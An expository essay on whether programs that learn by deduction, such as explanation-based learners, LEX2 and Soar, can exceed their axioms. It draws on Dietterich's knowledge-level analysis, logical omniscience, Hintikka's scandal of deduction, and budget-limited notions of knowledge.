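# Deductive closure and search cost as limits on self-improving systems

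## Axioms, derivation and learning by explanation

Some programs learn without taking in new facts. They start with facts and rules, derive conclusions from them, and store those conclusions to avoid deriving them again. This raises the questions of whether such a program has learned anything, since its starting facts and rules already implied every conclusion, and whether it can keep improving.

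In the 1980s, machine-learning researchers argued about how far a program can improve by reasoning from what it already knows, using examples such as programs that recognised cups or solved textbook integrals. One view is that a program's starting knowledge limits what it can ever learn by reasoning. Another is that few programs get near that limit, because working out what a set of rules implies takes so much computation that most of the implications are never found. The argument matters again because some of the strongest recent systems learn in a related way, by playing huge numbers of games against themselves knowing only the rules, or by writing proofs that a computer checks line by line.

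### A closure small enough to list

A system's axioms are the facts, rules and inference steps that it has at the start. In work on a particular subject, such as chess or circuit design, researchers usually call them the domain theory. An inference rule lets the system derive a statement from ones it already holds. The most common one derives "B" from "if A then B" and "A". A proof of a statement is a chain of such steps from the axioms to that statement. The deductive closure is the set of all statements that have a proof, whether or not anyone has found it.

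Patrick Winston and colleagues wrote a program in 1983 that learned what a cup looks like, and later papers took the example over. A simplified version makes a good toy. Take one particular mug and six facts about it: it is light, it has a handle, it has a flat bottom, it has a hollow that points upwards, it is red, and it belongs to Edgar. Then add four rules:

1. Anything light with a handle is liftable.
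2. Anything with a flat bottom is stable.
3. Anything with a hollow that points upwards is an open vessel.
4. Anything liftable and stable that is also an open vessel is a cup.

The closure contains the six facts because they are axioms. Rule 1 adds that the mug is liftable, rule 2 that it is stable and rule 3 that it is an open vessel. Rule 4 then adds that it is a cup. The process stops at these ten statements, since no rule has "is a cup" or "is red" among its conditions. The closure does not include whether the mug leaks, and a faster computer would not change that.

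The count of ten covers plain statements about the mug and allows only the "if A then B" step. Full logic also permits endless compounds, such as "the mug is red or it leaks", and the joining of rules end to end into longer rules. The programs of the 1980s learned joined rules of this kind.

### Learning from one example by proving it

Explanation-based learning needs only one example, because the program proves why the example works and then generalises the proof. Most other learning programs of the early 1980s compared many examples and looked for what they had in common. The explanation-based approach goes back at least to the robot planner STRIPS in 1972, and several groups revived it independently around 1981 to 1983. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) gave it a common form and includes the concept of a cup among its worked examples.

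Their program starts with a functional definition of a cup as a liftable, stable, open vessel. A vision system cannot use that definition, because a camera records only shapes. So the program takes four inputs: the functional definition (the "goal concept"), rules connecting structure to function (the "domain theory"), one example of a cup, and a statement of which terms the finished rule may use (the "operationality criterion"). Here the criterion allows only visible structure, such as handles and flat bottoms. Without it, the functional definition would already count as a correct answer, and the program would have nothing to learn.

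The program first explains the example by proving that the mug is a cup. It works down from the goal. A cup must be liftable, stable and open, and rule 1 establishes that the mug is liftable because it is light and has a handle. The program proves stability and openness in the same way. The proof uses four of the six facts. The other two, that the mug is red and that it belongs to Edgar, do not appear in the proof, so the program can discard them as irrelevant after one example. A program that learns by comparing examples would need examples of mugs with other colours and owners before it could discard these facts.

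Then it generalises. It pushes the goal back through the proof one rule at a time, asking what has to hold for that rule to deliver the conclusion it delivered here. For the mug this comes down to replacing the mug by a variable:

light(x) and has-handle(x) and has-flat-bottom(x) and has-upward-hollow(x) → cup(x)

Finally, the program stores the result alongside its other rules. The next mug then takes one rule application instead of four. Because the new rule follows from the old ones, the closure of the toy example still contains ten statements about the mug after the rule is added.

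Replacing names by variables is not always enough, as another of their examples shows. A box with volume 1 and density 0.1 sits safely on an end table. The domain theory contains the rule that weight is volume times density, a default weight of 5 for end tables, and the rule that a thing may safely go on top of anything heavier. If the program replaced only the names of the objects, its rule would cover boxes of exactly that volume and density. If it replaced the numbers as well, each by a variable of its own, it would lose the link between volume, density and weight. Pushing the goal back through the proof keeps the link. Safe stacking requires that x weigh less than y; the weight of x comes from its volume and density, and the weight of y from the default for end tables. The rule that comes out is:

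volume(x) × density(x) < 5 and end-table(y) → safe-to-stack(x, y)

The generalized rule keeps the 5 because it came from the domain theory, and drops the 1 and the 0.1 because they belonged only to this box. A program that compares examples would have to work through a great many simpler, useless conditions before it reached one on the product of two features. One useless condition that Mitchell and colleagues suggest is that the owners of the two objects are of different sexes.

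A rule that a program learns this way is only as reliable as the axioms behind it. In *Explanation-Based Learning*, DeJong and Mooney (1986) describe a cup with a suitcase handle arching over the top. It is light, has a handle and passes every other test, so the program can prove that it is a cup, but a hand on the handle gets in the way of drinking. They propose that when a learned rule fails, the program should go back over its proof and find the step responsible. In 1986 they knew of no program that clearly did this, and a program could do it only after someone had tried drinking from the cup.

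The learned rule follows from the domain theory without the example, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a program could in principle do without examples. In practice, such a program would spend its effort designing every possible kind of cup, including cups that nobody will ever make. The mug adds nothing to the program's knowledge of what makes something a cup, but it shows which of the many derivable rules is worth deriving. This suggests that the closure and the cost of searching it are separate matters.

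### Rules about how to reason

Symbolic integration looks more like self-improvement than recognising cups does, because the program learns from its own solutions. LEX2, which Tom Mitchell and Paul Utgoff built at Rutgers University, solved integrals by applying operations in sequence, such as moving a constant outside the integral sign or applying the power rule. Many operations are legal at any point but few of them help, so a program that tries them all runs into dead ends. LEX2 tried to learn when each operation was worth using.

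Suppose it has solved ∫7x² dx by moving the 7 outside and then applying the power rule, which turns xʳ into xʳ⁺¹/(r+1). The goal concept this time is a class of situations, namely those in which moving the constant outside is useful. The definition of useful is that the expression is still unsolved and that the move leads to something solvable. The proof for this case is short. The starting expression contains an integral sign, so it is unsolved; after the two operations no integral sign remains, so the problem is solved. LEX2 now pushes the condition "no integral sign remains" backwards through both operations. The power rule works for every exponent except −1, where it would divide by zero, and any constant can move outside. What comes out is a piece of advice:

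if the problem has the form ∫a·xʳ dx with r ≠ −1, move the constant outside

The program has drawn a rule from a record of its own reasoning on one solved exercise. The rule applies to infinitely many other exercises and changes how the program will reason next time.

Ellman's 1989 survey, *Explanation-Based Learning*, describes the loop that LEX2 ran. One module generated a problem and another tried to solve it. A critic then marked which moves lay on the path to the solution, and a generaliser turned those moves into conditions on when to use each operation. Tighter conditions led to fewer dead ends, so the solver could handle a wider range of problems within a fixed time limit, and each newly solved problem could be used to derive further conditions. No human expert had to demonstrate a solution. People understandably thought this loop might continue for a long time.

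Learning improved LEX2's performance in the early stages, and then new conditions stopped helping. The conditions specified which operation to apply to a given expression but gave no direct guidance on which of several half-finished expressions to work on, and that choice became the bottleneck. LEX2's proofs also covered only successes. Proving a move useless would require showing that every continuation from it fails, which Ellman notes can mean reasoning about a very large number of expressions. LEX2 handled its failures by the older method of comparing examples. The best-known early case of a program improving its own reasoning was therefore limited by search well before it could have run out of consequences to derive.

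DeJong and Mooney give the clearest account of why the improvement might compound. Once a program has stored a general plan, it can use that plan as a single step in later explanations. A program with limited resources can then follow reasoning that was previously too long for it, and each new explanation may yield another plan to build with. They also illustrate the difficulty of working alone, using a program whose knowledge includes Ohm's law, the conservation of energy and a good deal of other physics, and which must find a way to turn electricity into light. A working lightbulb follows from that physics, but finding it unaided would take a massive search, comparable to Edison's, and the program might arrive at a neon tube instead. The hint "try tungsten" adds very little to the program's knowledge, but it makes the job much easier, though still difficult, because it removes most of the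 search.

By the end of the 1980s, several groups were using the method to speed up search. *Explanation-based learning* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1989) describes PRODIGY, a problem solver that learned rules for steering its own search from successful decisions, failures that wasted a lot of search, and goals that interfered with each other. The rules were meant to cut total search time, but they could fail to do so because the program also had to spend time checking them.

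More recent systems mostly store what they learn in a neural network rather than in written rules, and their parts have different names. A policy is the part of a learned system that proposes the next move, proof step or word, as LEX2's conditions did for integrals. A verifier is a program that decides mechanically whether a proposed answer, proof or program is correct. LEX2's check for a leftover integral sign was a rudimentary verifier. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, and an update makes the choices that earned reward more likely.

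Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their method of learning by explanation seems to yield no truly new knowledge, since the learner only restates or deduces what it already knew implicitly. Thomas Dietterich built this point into a classification of learning programs. They accept that it is true but call it "somewhat misleading". In chess, for example, even the optimal strategy follows from the legal moves and the definition of checkmate, so someone who has been told these knows in principle everything about the game, yet learning to play well is still difficult. They nevertheless consider the method's dependence on its domain theory a significant limitation. Chess is unusual in having a complete domain theory. The available theories of the weather or the stock market are too weak to prove the right prediction, however long a program reasons from them.

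## The argument that a deductive learner cannot exceed its axioms

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that learning by explanation yields no truly new knowledge. Two more claims turn that concession into an argument that such a learner cannot go on improving for ever. The full argument has three premises:

1. A learner that only reasons from its axioms ends up only with consequences of those axioms.
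2. Consequences of what a system already knows are not new knowledge.
3. Improvement without limit needs new knowledge.

If all three premises are true, a purely deductive learner can keep improving only if it receives input from outside. The argument is valid as long as "new knowledge" means the same thing throughout, and most of its problems come from that phrase. Premise 1 holds by the definition of deductive closure. Premise 2 depends on what it means for a program to know something, and Dietterich took his definition from the computer scientist Allen Newell.

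### Knowledge without mechanism

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic gates, or programs. Each level leaves out details of the one below, so a programmer can ignore voltages. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) proposed another level above the program, which describes a system only by its knowledge, its goals, and the actions it can take. Its one law is the principle of rationality: if a system knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell described knowledge as "a potential for generating action", so how a machine stores it makes no difference at this level.

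Newell did not discuss learning. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, examined learning programs at this level, starting with the example of a monkey in a room with a chair and some bananas that hang out of reach. The monkey knows that it can push the chair, climb on it, and grasp the bananas from there. To predict that the monkey will do all this in order, an observer has to assume that if it knows what each step does, it also knows what the whole sequence does. Dietterich made this assumption explicit as an axiom of "knowledge closure", which states that an agent that knows a body of facts also knows every deductive consequence of them.

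Premise 2 follows from this axiom. Under it, a program that holds the six facts about the mug and the four rules already knows that the mug is a cup before it makes any inference, so it cannot learn that fact or anything else in the closure.

Dietterich acknowledged that real machines cannot compute a whole closure, which would take unlimited time and memory, and wrote that "most knowledge level specifications are unimplementable". He defended the knowledge level as an ideal against which to measure real systems, and Newell too called it an approximation. Logicians have long debated whether to credit a reasoner with everything its premises imply, a problem known as logical omniscience.

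### Three kinds of learner

The axiom gives an exact test for learning. Suppose an observer credits a program with knowledge K1 at one time and K2 at a later time. The program has learned at the knowledge level if K2 > K1, meaning that K2 settles the truth or falsity of every statement that K1 settled and of at least one more. Dietterich calls the extra statement a novel fact. K2 may give an old statement a different truth value, so a program that corrects a mistake can still pass the test if it also settles a new statement. A program that no longer settles a statement it once settled fails, even if it settles new ones.

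Storing the learned rule about cups did not change the ten statements about the mug, so K2 equals K1. If the owner then mentions that the mug leaks, the program can settle an eleventh statement, and K2 exceeds K1.

Dietterich applied the test to existing programs and found that they fell into three classes. One class includes LEX2 and its predecessor LEX, which learned its advice about integrals by comparing examples. Both start with the full set of integration operations. A breadth-first search, which tries every single operation, then every sequence of two, then of three, and so on, would solve any problem solvable with those operations if it had enough time and space. The learned advice speeds up the search but adds no answers that breadth-first search could not reach. Dietterich calls this symbol-level learning and defines it as "improvement in computational performance" that leaves the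 knowledge-level description of the system unchanged.

MRS, a database program by Michael Genesereth that answers questions by deduction, passes the test. Suppose a user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. MRS then confirms that Socrates is mortal, but it returns no answer about Homer. When the user adds that Homer is a man, MRS also confirms that Homer is mortal. It has gained two facts from one, because a rule it already had applied to the new fact. Few people would call MRS a learning program, yet it gains knowledge where LEX2 does not. Dietterich calls this deductive knowledge-level learning.

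AQ11 and ID3, which draw general rules from examples, are harder to describe as deductive. Suppose AQ11 is given a small red square and a big black circle, both labelled pretty, and a small black circle labelled not pretty. It concludes that everything big or red is pretty. The examples do not imply this, since "everything big or square is pretty" fits them just as well. AQ11 chooses between such rules by their form, preferring general rules with few alternatives in them. One could still call this deduction by crediting AQ11 with a suitable prior belief about prettiness. But AQ11 also derived rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples, and there one would have to suppose that it already knew something about soybeans. Dietterich calls this "absurd". He accepts that such programs end up knowing more than their inputs imply, and calls what they do nondeductive knowledge-level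 learning.

The most exact source for the ceiling argument is his conclusion about the deductive programs. He wrote that without external inputs, a deductive system "has no source of novelty" and can only compute consequences of what it already implicitly knows.

Dietterich later rewrote the whole account in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* to correct what he called the "imprecision and confusion" of the first version. He replaced the axiom with a thought experiment in which a program gets unlimited computation before it acts and is then credited with whatever knowledge explains what it does. For a deterministic program that receives no input, the experiment gives the same result on a Monday and on the Friday of that week. The program may have stored some intermediate results by Friday, but these only reduce the computation it has left to do. Dietterich concluded that a program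 gains knowledge if and only if it receives input and the input changes its behaviour. The training mug does not meet the second condition, because the program would have classified every mug the same way without it.

This proof does not use axioms or rules of inference, so it covers any closed, deterministic program, including one that guesses or generalises. Premise 1 is then a special case of a broader result.

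Neither version includes the third premise. Dietterich counted symbol-level learning as learning, thought the prospects for a theory of it "excellent", and sketched one based on moving parts of the test for a correct answer into the procedure that generates candidates. The ideal symbol-level learner improves a system's performance as far as possible without changing what the system knows. This kind of learning therefore has a limit, but Dietterich did not estimate how far away it is, and a chess program that reached it would play perfect chess. Anyone who uses his classification to argue that self-improvement soon reaches its limit needs to supply that estimate.

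Dietterich was much harder on the claims made for learning by explanation. Its supporters had contrasted their "justified" generalisations with the unjustified leaps of programs such as AQ11. He answered that the generalisations are justified only because systems that learn by explanation "already know the right answer", whereas a system that is trying to acquire knowledge by definition does not. He therefore thought the two kinds of system were too different to compare.

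### The grandmaster who learns nothing

Dietterich's most extreme illustration of his definition is chess, whose rules already imply perfect play. His ideal player "knows the outcome of every possible game" on hearing the rules, while an ordinary person who hears them plays badly. Dietterich admitted that the knowledge-level description "fails totally" as a prediction about people or real programs.

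This account also describes study poorly. A grandmaster begins with the rules, so years of practice count as symbol-level learning, as does LEX's practice at integrals. The same holds for the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, which improved with play, and for the much stronger programs that have since learned chess and Go from the rules alone. Dietterich called the conclusion "very unsatisfying", because grandmasters do seem to know more than novices who merely know the rules.

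His remedy was to divide the grandmaster into two parts. One has the rules and could in principle search every line of play to the end. The other is a large store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The store starts empty and grows with study. Because it receives the results of the first part's analysis from outside itself, it learns at the knowledge level. LEX divides in the same way. Its problem solver can integrate from the start, while the component that holds the advice begins with none and gains it by analysing the solver's searches.

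This preserves the intuition about grandmasters but considerably weakens the ceiling argument. Whether a system has learned now depends on where an observer draws its boundary, and the definition doesn't specify where. A closed system can gain nothing as a whole while the part that chooses the moves gains every year, and that part is what matters for predicting how well the player will do in a game.

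In his later version, Dietterich considered drawing the system's boundary at both extremes. If it shrinks far enough, everything learns, since even a simple memory unit gives different outputs depending on what someone stored in it. If it expands to include the whole universe, and the universe is closed, no input can cross it and all learning is probably symbol-level learning. Every scientific discovery would then be in the same class as LEX's heuristics, so "no new knowledge" would be a weaker limit than it sounds. The distinction is still useful for systems of ordinary size, because it separates a program that someone keeps informed from one left with only its starting knowledge.

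### A learner that believes at random

After showing that a deductive system needs input, Dietterich asked whether a nondeductive system does too. In 1986 he thought it did not, and he invented a program called the hash learner to prove it. The program generates a string of random bits and tries to parse it as a logical sentence. If the string can't be parsed, the program discards it. Otherwise, the program checks whether the sentence is consistent with everything in its knowledge base, and adds it if so. Then it generates another string.

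Suppose the hash learner starts with the ten statements we know about the mug. Eventually the string "the mug leaks" comes up. None of the ten statements contradicts it, so the learner believes it. If "the mug does not leak" had come up first, the learner would have believed that instead, and "the mug leaks" would have failed the check. Either way, it can now settle a statement that it could not settle before, so it passes the test for knowledge-level learning, and it can keep passing without ever receiving an input.

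Dietterich mentions a real program with some of the same properties, Douglas Lenat's AM. It took no input while it ran and built up a large system of mathematical concepts by altering and combining the ones it had. Heuristics guided its changes, so it was far from random, but Dietterich held that it too knew more at the end than at the beginning.

The hash learner shows that going beyond one's axioms is easy. Knowledge in Newell's sense only has to explain behaviour, and Dietterich later pointed out that it "can be completely inaccurate". A belief about the mug that came from a random string gives the learner no information about the mug. AQ11's leaps are also unjustified as deductions, but its rule must at least agree with the labelled examples, whereas the hash learner's new beliefs must agree only with its old ones. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that improvement needs new beliefs that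 there is some reason to accept, and observing the mug is one way to get such a reason. It cannot mean that improvement needs knowledge which is new in the sense of premise 2, because a learner can easily generate unlimited amounts of that knowledge and nearly all of its value is missing without a reason to accept it.

Dietterich's later version reversed the verdict. It requires outside input for all knowledge-level learning and counts any genuine source of randomness, such as a reading of the system clock, as input. The hash learner is therefore no longer a closed system if it gets its bits from such a source. If it instead computes them by a fixed formula whose output only looks random, it is deterministic and would reach the same beliefs on every run given unlimited computation, so it counts as having known from the start whether the mug leaks.

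It is strange to credit the program with that, since the answer doesn't follow from anything it believes about mugs. This happens because the definition counts everything a program would eventually believe, with or without grounds. If a program makes only valid inferences, these beliefs stay within its deductive closure. A program that guesses can end up with beliefs far outside its closure and still have learned nothing by the later definition.

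### The reply from the Soar group

The researchers with most reason to worry about the argument, including Newell himself, were building Soar, a problem-solving program meant as a basis for general intelligence. Soar has a single learning mechanism, called chunking. When the program cannot determine its next step, it sets up a subgoal and works on it. It then stores a rule whose conditions are the features of the situation that the work depended on and whose action is the result. When those conditions recur, the rule fires and Soar skips the work. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987), a survey of what the mechanism had done so far, describes chunking as a variant of learning by explanation. In a version of Soar that configured computers, chunking cut the number of steps needed to repeat a task by a factor of 20 to 200.

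The Soar group had adopted the hypothesis that chunking was enough for all learning, so the argument that stored derivations can never hold anything new challenged a central assumption of the project. Steier and colleagues acknowledged that "doubts have been raised" about whether chunking could acquire new facts. In *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987) responded to this argument with two simple memory tasks, recognising an object Soar had seen before and recalling it on demand.

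Soar cannot learn to recall an object by copying it directly from its input. A chunk's conditions include whatever the work depended on, so the resulting rule would fire only when the object was already in view. The researchers therefore gave Soar a space in which it could construct any possible object from pieces it already had, as one can spell any string from the alphabet. When an object to be remembered appears in the input, Soar builds a copy in that space, and chunking stores the construction as a rule that can produce the object later. During recall, all the stored rules fire and then Soar stops, which separates the objects it has learned from the endless others it could build.

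Soar could already have built everything it stored in this way, so in one sense the stored rule stays inside the closure. But before Soar was shown the object, it had no reason to produce that particular one when asked for an object it had seen. The object itself is the outside input, and it singles out one of all the possible constructions.

In 1990, Rosenbloom and Aasman turned this into a general account in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*. They were answering a version of the ceiling objection that Prieditis and, separately, van Harmelen and Bundy had raised two years earlier. The objection was that explanation-based learning does not strictly need its training example, because partial evaluation, a standard technique for speeding up a program by doing some of its computation in advance, could produce the same rules. Van Harmelen and Bundy titled their paper *Explanation-based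 generalization = partial evaluation*.

Rosenbloom and Aasman replied that this holds only if the system fully believes its domain theory to begin with. Suppose a program can generate the statement that dolphins are mammals but believes that they are fish. Someone tells it that Fred, a dolphin, is warm-blooded. The program can explain this using "dolphins are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded". It could have built the same explanation before anyone mentioned Fred, but it would have had little reason to believe it without the report. In the extreme case, the system can generate every possible statement from its domain theory but believes none of them, and instances from outside filter what it comes to believe. Partial evaluation of such a theory would yield many rules but no grounds for trusting any of them.

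They also ran a small case of learning from examples in Soar. The target concept, "good", covered every mobile object, whatever its shape or size. Soar first received a large, wheeled square labelled good. It listed every category the example belonged to, so the candidates for movement were "wheeled", "mobile" and "any". A large ellipse on tracks, also labelled good, ruled out "wheeled" and every shape category narrower than "any". A large rectangle that could not move, labelled not good, then ruled out "any" for movement and left "mobile". Chunking stored each of these eliminations as a rule. Soar's starting theory could express the final definition but did not favour it, and the three labels led Soar to it.

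This answers the objection that a mechanism for storing derivations can only make a system faster. It does not answer the other half of the ceiling argument, because a person supplied the string, the report or the labels in every one of these demonstrations. Dietterich started from the opposing view and reached nearly the same position. He described chunking as "generalized caching", which by itself guarantees only symbol-level learning, but agreed that Soar can learn at the knowledge level once it also accepts input from its environment.

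The Soar work does change what can be inferred from a system's deductive closure. A generator that can produce every statement can also produce every statement's negation, so a limit on what it can derive rules nothing out. What such a system learns depends on the filter, which in this work was information from people who could see the object or knew the right label.

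## Whether a reasoner knows what its premises imply

The idea behind premise 2, that the consequences of what a system already knows are not new knowledge, is much older than Dietterich's axiom. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation, with her own notes, of Menabrea's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, which describes a mechanical computer that Babbage never finished. In Note G she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that its job was to make available "what we are already acquainted with". But in a less quoted passage she also expected that rearranging mathematics to suit the engine would throw many subjects "into new lights".

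*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) treats Ada Lovelace's remark as an objection to the idea of thinking machines. One version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that all consequences of a fact "spring into the mind simultaneously with it". People who forget that this is false, he wrote, go on to assume that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences", which is premise 2 almost word for word. He expected his critics to answer that his surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. Even if they are right, the consequence was new to him.

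Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. Wiener pointed to checkers machines that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Arthur Samuel, who had written such a program, sided with Lovelace in a reply in *Science* (1960). Malfunctions aside, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or derived from them by the programmer's rules.

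Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than they seemed to, because Samuel was describing what follows from a program and Wiener was concerned with how long people need to work that out. Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he argued that understanding it could take them longer than the machine takes to act, so their criticism would come too late.

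### Logical omniscience and the scandal of deduction

In 1962, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published a logic of knowledge that gave a precise form to the assumption that people know everything their knowledge implies. In this logic, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits what they know. Any consequence of their knowledge is also true in all those worlds, so they know it too. Truths of logic and mathematics hold in every possible world, so under this definition everybody knows all of them.

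Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four ways to avoid the conclusion that an agent knows everything its premises imply. The first is to list the statements the agent knows. The second is to require the agent to be aware of a statement before it counts as known. The third is to credit the agent with whatever its own algorithm can work out, and the fourth is to admit "impossible" worlds in which the laws of logic fail. Listing is the easiest, but Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a bare list does not explain how or why anyone knows what is on it.

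Hintikka also named a related problem, the "scandal of deduction". A common theory measures the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out, so it adds no information, and a mathematical theorem contains no information. This makes it hard to explain why people prove things.

Hintikka answered that reasoners have to work with more possibilities than there really are, because some descriptions of the world contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Surface information is measured by counting every description as possible unless it is visibly contradictory, and depth information by counting only the consistent ones. He sorted descriptions by how many individuals they relate to one another at once, and a contradiction can stay hidden until the description is extended to one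 more individual. A deduction that exposes the contradiction removes an apparent possibility, so surface information goes up and depth information stays the same. Premise 2 is therefore true of depth information but false of surface information. No program can compute depth information in general, because no program can decide for every statement in this logic whether it is consistent.

Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi argued in 2009 that Hintikka had only partly resolved the scandal of deduction. On his measure, deduction adds information only when it brings further individuals into the description, which reasoning with only "and", "or" and "not" never does. One can write a Sudoku puzzle entirely in those terms, so solving even the hardest Sudoku would add no information.

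In "The Enduring Scandal of Deduction", D'Agostino and Floridi consider whether a reasoner has to suppose something it does not hold, as when a Sudoku solver pencils in a 3 to see whether it leads to a contradiction. They call this virtual information, and they grade an inference by how deeply such suppositions must be nested. If the depth of nesting is fixed, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows within that limit. Without a limit, the system is equivalent to classical propositional logic. The proof that the mug is a cup needs no suppositions, so on this account it is uninformative.

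### The factors of 2^67 − 1

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included 2^67 − 1 in a list of numbers that he claimed were prime. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it is not, but his method did not produce the factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Checking this by hand takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Finding it is far more work, even with help from theory. Mathematicians had long known that any prime factor of this number must be one more than a multiple of 134 and must leave a remainder of 1 or 7 when divided by 8. Someone who tried every such candidate in order would reach Cole's smaller factor on the 722,790th attempt, after almost twenty years at a hundred long divisions a day. Cole had a better method, and according to a well-known story it still took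 him three years of Sundays. A laptop can do all 722,790 divisions in well under a second.

The factors follow from the ordinary rules of arithmetic, which Mersenne knew as well as Cole did. If people know all the consequences of what they know, Mersenne knew the factors of a number he believed was prime. That belief contradicts arithmetic, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the closure of his beliefs contains every statement, true or false. If we treat him as believing everything in that closure, we can't predict what he would say.

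Aaronson takes a smaller example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but few can quickly give the prime factors of 1591, although the two questions have the same content. Whether someone knows a fact can therefore depend on how they are asked. It also depends on more than having met the fact before. A reader has probably come across the fact that 91 is not prime but may need a moment to recall it. The same reader can say at once that 83,190 is not prime, even without having seen that number before.

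### Knowledge for reasoners with limited time

Standard probability theory also has this problem, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to follow the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In the same year the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that a person's probabilities should allow for whatever is possible as far as that person knows. Someone may know p, and know that p implies q, and still not know q because they have never put the two together. When they do, their probabilities can change even though they have observed nothing new.

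Artificial intelligence researchers reached similar definitions. In *Machine Learning*, a later survey of the field, Dietterich presented his own definition, which he now called "deductive closure knowledge", alongside two others. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had separated implicit beliefs, which make up the closure, from explicit ones. Dietterich suggested that a belief could count as explicit if the program has it stored or can compute it within a fixed time. A program then also learns when it becomes fast enough to compute a new answer within that time. He noted the drawback that an ordinary compiler, which translates a program into faster code, also counts as producing learning.

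Leslie Valiant's definition is mainly about evidence. A program has learned a fact if it can guarantee that its version is probably approximately correct, meaning that with high probability it will be wrong on only a small share of future cases. Lucky guesses do not qualify, and neither do the hash learner's random beliefs about the mug, which both of the other definitions count as learning.

Aaronson starts with know-how, such as knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, which he describes as having an internal method for answering a large family of questions. He suggests adding that the method must answer them in a reasonable time. On this view, a person can know how to multiply 43 by 37 without knowing how to factor 1591, because they can have a fast method for multiplying but not one for factoring.

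Aaronson makes the same point with the example of "known" primes. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than that" also picks out exactly one number, and a program could eventually print that number, but no mathematician would accept the phrase as a new record. According to Aaronson, this is because we know a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but no similarly fast method for the second.

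Someone who can do two things can also do them one after the other, but crediting a reasoner with everything it can do by combining its skills does not make it omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham wrote down axioms for efficient computation, starting from simple operations such as addition and multiplication and adding rules for combining them. The functions these axioms generate are exactly those a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A reasoner that can do the simple operations and combine them by these rules is still limited to those functions.

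Aaronson raises several objections to his own proposal. One question can belong to many families, so 432,150 is hard to classify if treated as an arbitrary large number but easy for anyone who notices the final zero. His method also compares how the number of steps grows as questions get longer, but ordinary chess has a board of fixed size. Perfect play would take roughly 10^60 steps, which technically counts as efficient because it is a constant. He concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience in general.

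*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) develops the approach based on probabilities. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises it over time, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A shorter account by the same group, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents each probability as the market price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The prices are good enough if no trader with a fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits.

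In a market version of Savage's bet, suppose that, for one remote digit of π after another, a share that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7 sells for 50 cents. A simple trader could sell those shares every time and win about nine times in ten, so a market that meets the criterion cannot keep making this mistake. Unless a quick calculation reveals some pattern in the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. Once someone computes a particular digit, the price of that share moves to a dollar or to nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the individual statements. These guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is much too slow for practical use.

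### Reach within a budget

Of these ideas, the time limit is the most useful for a program that learns by reasoning. A system's reach within a budget, written R(S, B), is the set of consequences that system S can find with an amount of computation B. If S makes only valid inferences, R(S, B) lies inside C, the deductive closure of its premises. Unlike C, R(S, B) need not be closed under deduction, so it can contain p and "if p then q" without containing q.

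In the mug example, with a budget of three rule applications, the original program can derive three statements beyond the six facts, but not "is a cup", because that proof takes four applications. After the program has stored the learned rule, it can prove that the mug is a cup in one application, with two left over, although C has not changed.

Stating a budget also answers the chess objection. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need more than 10^34 years for 10^60 steps, so perfect play by that method is infeasible regardless of how the growth rate is classified.

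A defender of premise 2 can reply that this only gives "know" a weaker meaning. But Newell introduced the knowledge level to predict what a system will do, and the definitions lead to different predictions.

| What "knows" covers | A mathematician in 1902, asked for the factors of 2^67 − 1 | The same person with a modern laptop | Anyone asked whether the mug leaks, given only the facts and rules |
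|---|---|---|---|
| The deductive closure | Gives them at once | No improvement | Cannot say |
| Reach within a budget | Cannot say | Gives them in under a second | Cannot say |
| A logical inductor's probabilities | Sure that factors exist, long odds against each candidate | Odds move to certainty | Odds that no computation will settle |

The first row is wrong about 1902 and about the laptop. It would also be wrong about an eavesdropper trying to break the encryption that protects much internet traffic. Aaronson notes that this encryption relies on the belief that factoring is much harder than multiplying. An eavesdropper who sees the product of two large primes has its factors in the closure of what they know, but still can't read the messages.

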